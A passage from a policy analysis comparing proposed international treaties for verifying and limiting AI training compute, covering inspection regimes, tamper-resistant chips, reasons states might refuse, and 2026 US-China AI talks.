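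A technical body would coordinate the checks and share everything it collected with the United States and China, which would also run their own checks. Any member could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours. But the coalition's Executive Council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. The draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's own council vote to stop it. That rule would be much better here, at least once the coalition's council had more than two members.

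A country accused of a breach would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. It would need consensus for this too, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. As a last resort, the draft lets any member use cyberattacks, seizures or military strikes against AI hardware, and the other members promise not to retaliate against a proportionate attack. A nuclear power whose data centre had just been bombed probably wouldn't keep that promise. The threat of attack is more credible against a small country. The coalition could also refuse to sell chips to countries that didn't join.

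Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will for this. Their ban is also extremely strict, since 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

### Treaties built on tamper-resistant chips

Aarne and Petrie propose using the chips themselves for some of the checks that inspectors would otherwise make. FlexHEG's sealed guarantee processors could prove to other countries that a training run stayed below a limit that governments had negotiated.

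Rival countries would have to trust the device, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor. Both processors would check the same work, and the chip would lock if their outputs differed. An international body would oversee production, keep a registry and test a random sample of finished chips. If it tested one in 1,000, the chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 sabotaged chips would be

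1 − 0.999^1000 = 0.63,

or 63%. For a batch of ten it would be only 1%. Sampling could therefore expose preparations for a large secret cluster, but it is poor protection against the theft of model weights, for which one sabotaged device may be enough.

The response to a breach depends on how governments configure the chips. If the chips only verify claims, other countries have to punish violations themselves, for example by blocking further chip sales. If the chips also enforce rules, they won't run forbidden work, and several governments must approve any change to the rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concedes that a country with its own chip factories could still leave the arrangement gradually by making chips without the device.

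The paper also estimates when staying in would be rational. In its model, an agreement holds if a country that breaks it has at most a 75% chance of winning the resulting race, the race carries at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and victory is worth no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. A rough calculation gives almost the same boundary. If the existing balance is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0, breaking the agreement is worth

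0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.01.

If leaders think victory is worth twice as much as the existing balance, the figure rises to 1.35 and they have a reason to cheat. The result therefore depends on what a few leaders believe about an unprecedented race.

Ansari assesses which mechanisms a treaty could use, but doesn't propose a treaty threshold. The most suitable mechanisms include on-chip meters and off-switches, which are also among the least developed. Ansari expects the leverage from concentrated chipmaking to end between 2032 and 2036. Metered chips might not be common enough until the end of 2034, which could be too late.

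| Proposal | Threshold | Verifier | Response to a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents for clusters; 10^22 FLOP for approval and 10^24 for the ban | Technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions, then force |
| Aarne and Petrie | Left to negotiation | Sealed chips, an international body and intelligence agencies | Sanctions or blocked sales, or chips that won't run the work |
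| Ansari | None | Inspectors now, on-chip meters later | No fixed procedure; off-switches are one option |

Ansari recommends starting with domestic rules, then making bilateral agreements, and only then attempting a global treaty. A domestic hardware permit would fit this order well, because its registry and trained inspectors would be useful at every later stage.

### Why states might refuse

A country that imports its chips might not want foreigners to be able to switch them off. Ansari warns that remote disabling would give a few chip-producing countries, chiefly the United States, a power that many others would find unacceptable. Nuclear inspections are an imperfect precedent because the International Atomic Energy Agency works with its members' consent and can't shut down a reactor remotely.

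Governments might also suspect hidden weaknesses in the chips. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. An open design would help, but flaws in a physical enclosure are harder to find than flaws in software.

Inspections could expose military and commercial secrets. MIRI's draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. This might satisfy military leaders, but it would also give a cheating government an obvious place to hide a training run.

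Countries with little computing power have another reason to refuse. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could amend the treaty without anyone else's vote. Two foreign governments might therefore decide what a country that relied on open-weight models could run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI.

### The case for a common standard

Supporters could answer that companies will face hardware rules anyway, and that one shared set would be better than several incompatible ones. If the United States required tracking in chips and China required proof that there was none, a chipmaker might have to make two products or abandon a market. Buyers would also benefit if one proof of compliance satisfied several governments. Aarne and Petrie make a narrower version of this argument, suggesting that international trust in the device would help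 commerce even if one country used it only for its own export rules.

The argument for a common standard should appeal to Nvidia and to buyers in countries such as Malaysia. It is less persuasive for China, because separate rules could protect Chinese chipmakers from foreign competition. It also does not address the fear of a remote switch, which would be more powerful if the standard were widely used.

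Governments may find it easier to agree on common customer checks than on common chips. Ansari cites the Financial Action Task Force as a model that needs no formal treaty. Its members adopt shared rules against money laundering and review one another's compliance. A similar group could agree on how cloud companies identify large customers and exchange warnings about them. A developer refused in one country would then find it harder to rent computing power in another, and no government would have to accept foreign control over its chips.

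### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. Public statements didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

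Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

It is unclear whether the negotiators discussed verifying compute. The incident channel wouldn't verify it by itself, because each government would choose what to report. The governments could still use the channel for a modest first exchange, such as lists of their largest AI data centres, which the other side's intelligence services could check against satellite images.
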